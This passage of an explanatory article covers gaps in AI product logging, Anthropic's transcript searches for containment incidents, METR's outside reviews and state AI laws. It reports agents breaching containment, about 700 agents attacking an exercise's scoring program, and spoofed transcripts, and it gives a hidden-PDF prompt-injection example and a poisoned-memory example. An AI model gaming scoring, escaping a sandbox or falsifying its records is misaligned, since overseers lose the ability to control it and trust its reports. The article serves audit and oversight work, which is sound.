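When a programmer moves from Claude Code in the terminal to a cloud session, the exported transcripts therefore no longer cover their work, even though the company's console settings still apply. OpenAI's logs, by contrast, cover Codex on the web as well as on the command line, according to Enkrypt AI, a company that sells AI monitoring. Enkrypt also confirms that ChatGPT Enterprise's logs don't cover applications built on OpenAI's API, so the bookkeeping app's maker has to keep its own.

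Companies have sometimes added logging well after launching a product. OpenAI added Codex usage logs in December 2025, months after Codex's launch. Anthropic added previously missing Cowork and Claude Code sessions to its exports, and its *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes this as closing a gap.

Atlas was a more serious case. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* stated that the browser sent no Compliance API logs and was outside the company's SOC 2 and ISO audits, in which independent auditors examine security controls. OpenAI advised customers to use only low-risk data with it, yet Atlas was on by default for Business workspaces. It still had these gaps in July 2026, shortly before OpenAI discontinued it.

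### What a transcript leaves out

Anthropic records local sessions on its own servers as requests reach its API. The transcript shows what Claude received and returned, but not everything that happened on the computer. If Claude ran a script called `tidy.py`, the transcript would include the command and whatever the script printed, but not necessarily which files the script deleted or which sites it contacted.

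The exported transcript also leaves out Claude's reasoning, the system prompt, images and PDFs. If a PDF invoice contained a hidden instruction to forward bank statements, an investigator might see only a placeholder for the PDF, followed by Claude's call to send an email. The export cuts long tool inputs and text results to 10,000 bytes by default, though an administrator can request up to about 1 MiB of each.

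The transcript doesn't include tool definitions or connector settings either, so it is a poor record of what Claude could do. Codex's optional event logs are better for this, because a company could search them for sessions that ran with full access. OpenAI also logs changes that administrators make to a workspace's Codex policies, according to its *Compliance API documentation*. Cowork can export event logs too, but only after an administrator chooses a destination.

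The companies keep these records for different periods. Anthropic stores transcripts of local sessions for six years by default. OpenAI keeps Codex's compliance logs for up to 30 days, so a customer can investigate an older incident only if it has already exported the logs. The 30-day limit could matter with a poisoned memory, which may sit unused for weeks before an agent acts on it.

A log can also be incomplete without anyone noticing. In November 2025, OpenAI split one of its internal services into several smaller ones and failed to set a variable that one of them needed to publish audit logs. OpenAI's API platform then lost records of 18 kinds of event, including the creation of API keys and the addition of users. A separate fault disrupted the monitoring that might have caught the problem, and OpenAI had no alert for a drop in the number of log entries.

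Customers reported the gap in February 2026, and OpenAI fixed it the same day. The company could reconstruct some events, but not who had carried them out or from which network address. OpenAI now checks for unexpected drops in each type of event. Customers can run a similar check by performing a known action on each surface, such as creating a test key, and confirming that it appears in the log.

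### Anthropic's transcript searches

Anthropic's search for testing incidents is an example of an audit that started from an incomplete list. Anthropic reports that in July 2026 it searched the transcripts of 141,006 cyber evaluation runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, which involved six of those runs.

The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic says it relied on AI agents for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. Staff found the missing set in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates risks from AI. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, that no review of the original 141,006 transcripts could have found.

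Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. These included all transcripts from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, as well as transcripts from many other evaluations and from reinforcement learning. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

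This is much stronger evidence than the first search, but the larger collection included only "many" of the non-cyber evaluations. The initial scan could also miss a containment failure that left no sign of internet access, such as a model reading files it should not have been able to open. Finding the four known incidents again is only a weak test of the method, because a search with a 50% chance of detecting each such incident would still find all four about 6% of the time.

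The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the problem as one in the evaluation supply chain, because one partner built all four environments. An inventory should include environments that suppliers run, even if the developer never configures them.

The same applies to a company auditing its own use of AI. If it starts from the products in its Compliance API, it will miss the bookkeeping app and any Claude Code sessions that use an API key. It could find more gaps like these by comparing that list with invoices from AI suppliers, network traffic and sign-in records.

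### Outside reviews by METR

An outside auditor can ask for records that customers never see. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6, along with other materials. METR found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in some parts.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies' redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can't confirm this independently, but the statement is more useful than an unexplained redaction.

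METR's October 2026 review, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was more critical. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July 2026, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

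Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would probably have been too optimistic. The review covered catastrophic risk, so it doesn't show whether, for example, Cowork's network limits work as documented.

METR also investigated the testing incidents. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR spent six days on site at OpenAI, unpaid, and published its findings on 26 August. METR concluded that about 700 agents took part in the attack, apparently to find out how the exercises' scoring program worked. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Investigators therefore need evidence that the agents can't alter, such as network records stored outside the sandbox.

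Anthropic announced its own agreement with METR in September. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend. The wider access should help METR avoid relying entirely on Anthropic's list of relevant transcripts.

More conventional audits cover company-wide controls such as who can access a system. OpenAI publishes a table showing which audit programmes cover each product, so customers can check whether a new product is included. But an audit certificate doesn't necessarily mean anyone has tried to break out of the product's sandbox.

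### What laws and voluntary commitments require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and explains how far outside evaluators were involved. Putting an existing model into a new browser extension would not seem to trigger another report unless the developer also substantially modified the model.

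The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A hijacked agent forwarding the invoice owner's bank statements would fall far below that threshold.

SB 53 addresses one difference between settings by requiring developers' frameworks to cover catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including risk from models that get around oversight. Developers may redact published documents for reasons such as cybersecurity, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. They generally have 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state.

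New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). If auditors mainly check whether a developer follows its own framework, they may not compare its products unless the framework sets limits for each one.

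The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to addressing product surfaces. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the voluntary code, which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lists a model's access to tools, the level of human oversight and the method of release among the sources of risk to consider. It also calls for evaluations that match the model's expected use, for example by giving it equivalent tools and scaffolding, which is a reason to test a coding agent in a realistic harness. But the chapter covers severe, large-scale risks from models and doesn't set a common sandbox or network rule for every product.

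The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is also voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The announced deadlines don't show whether those standards will require companies to test containment separately on each surface.
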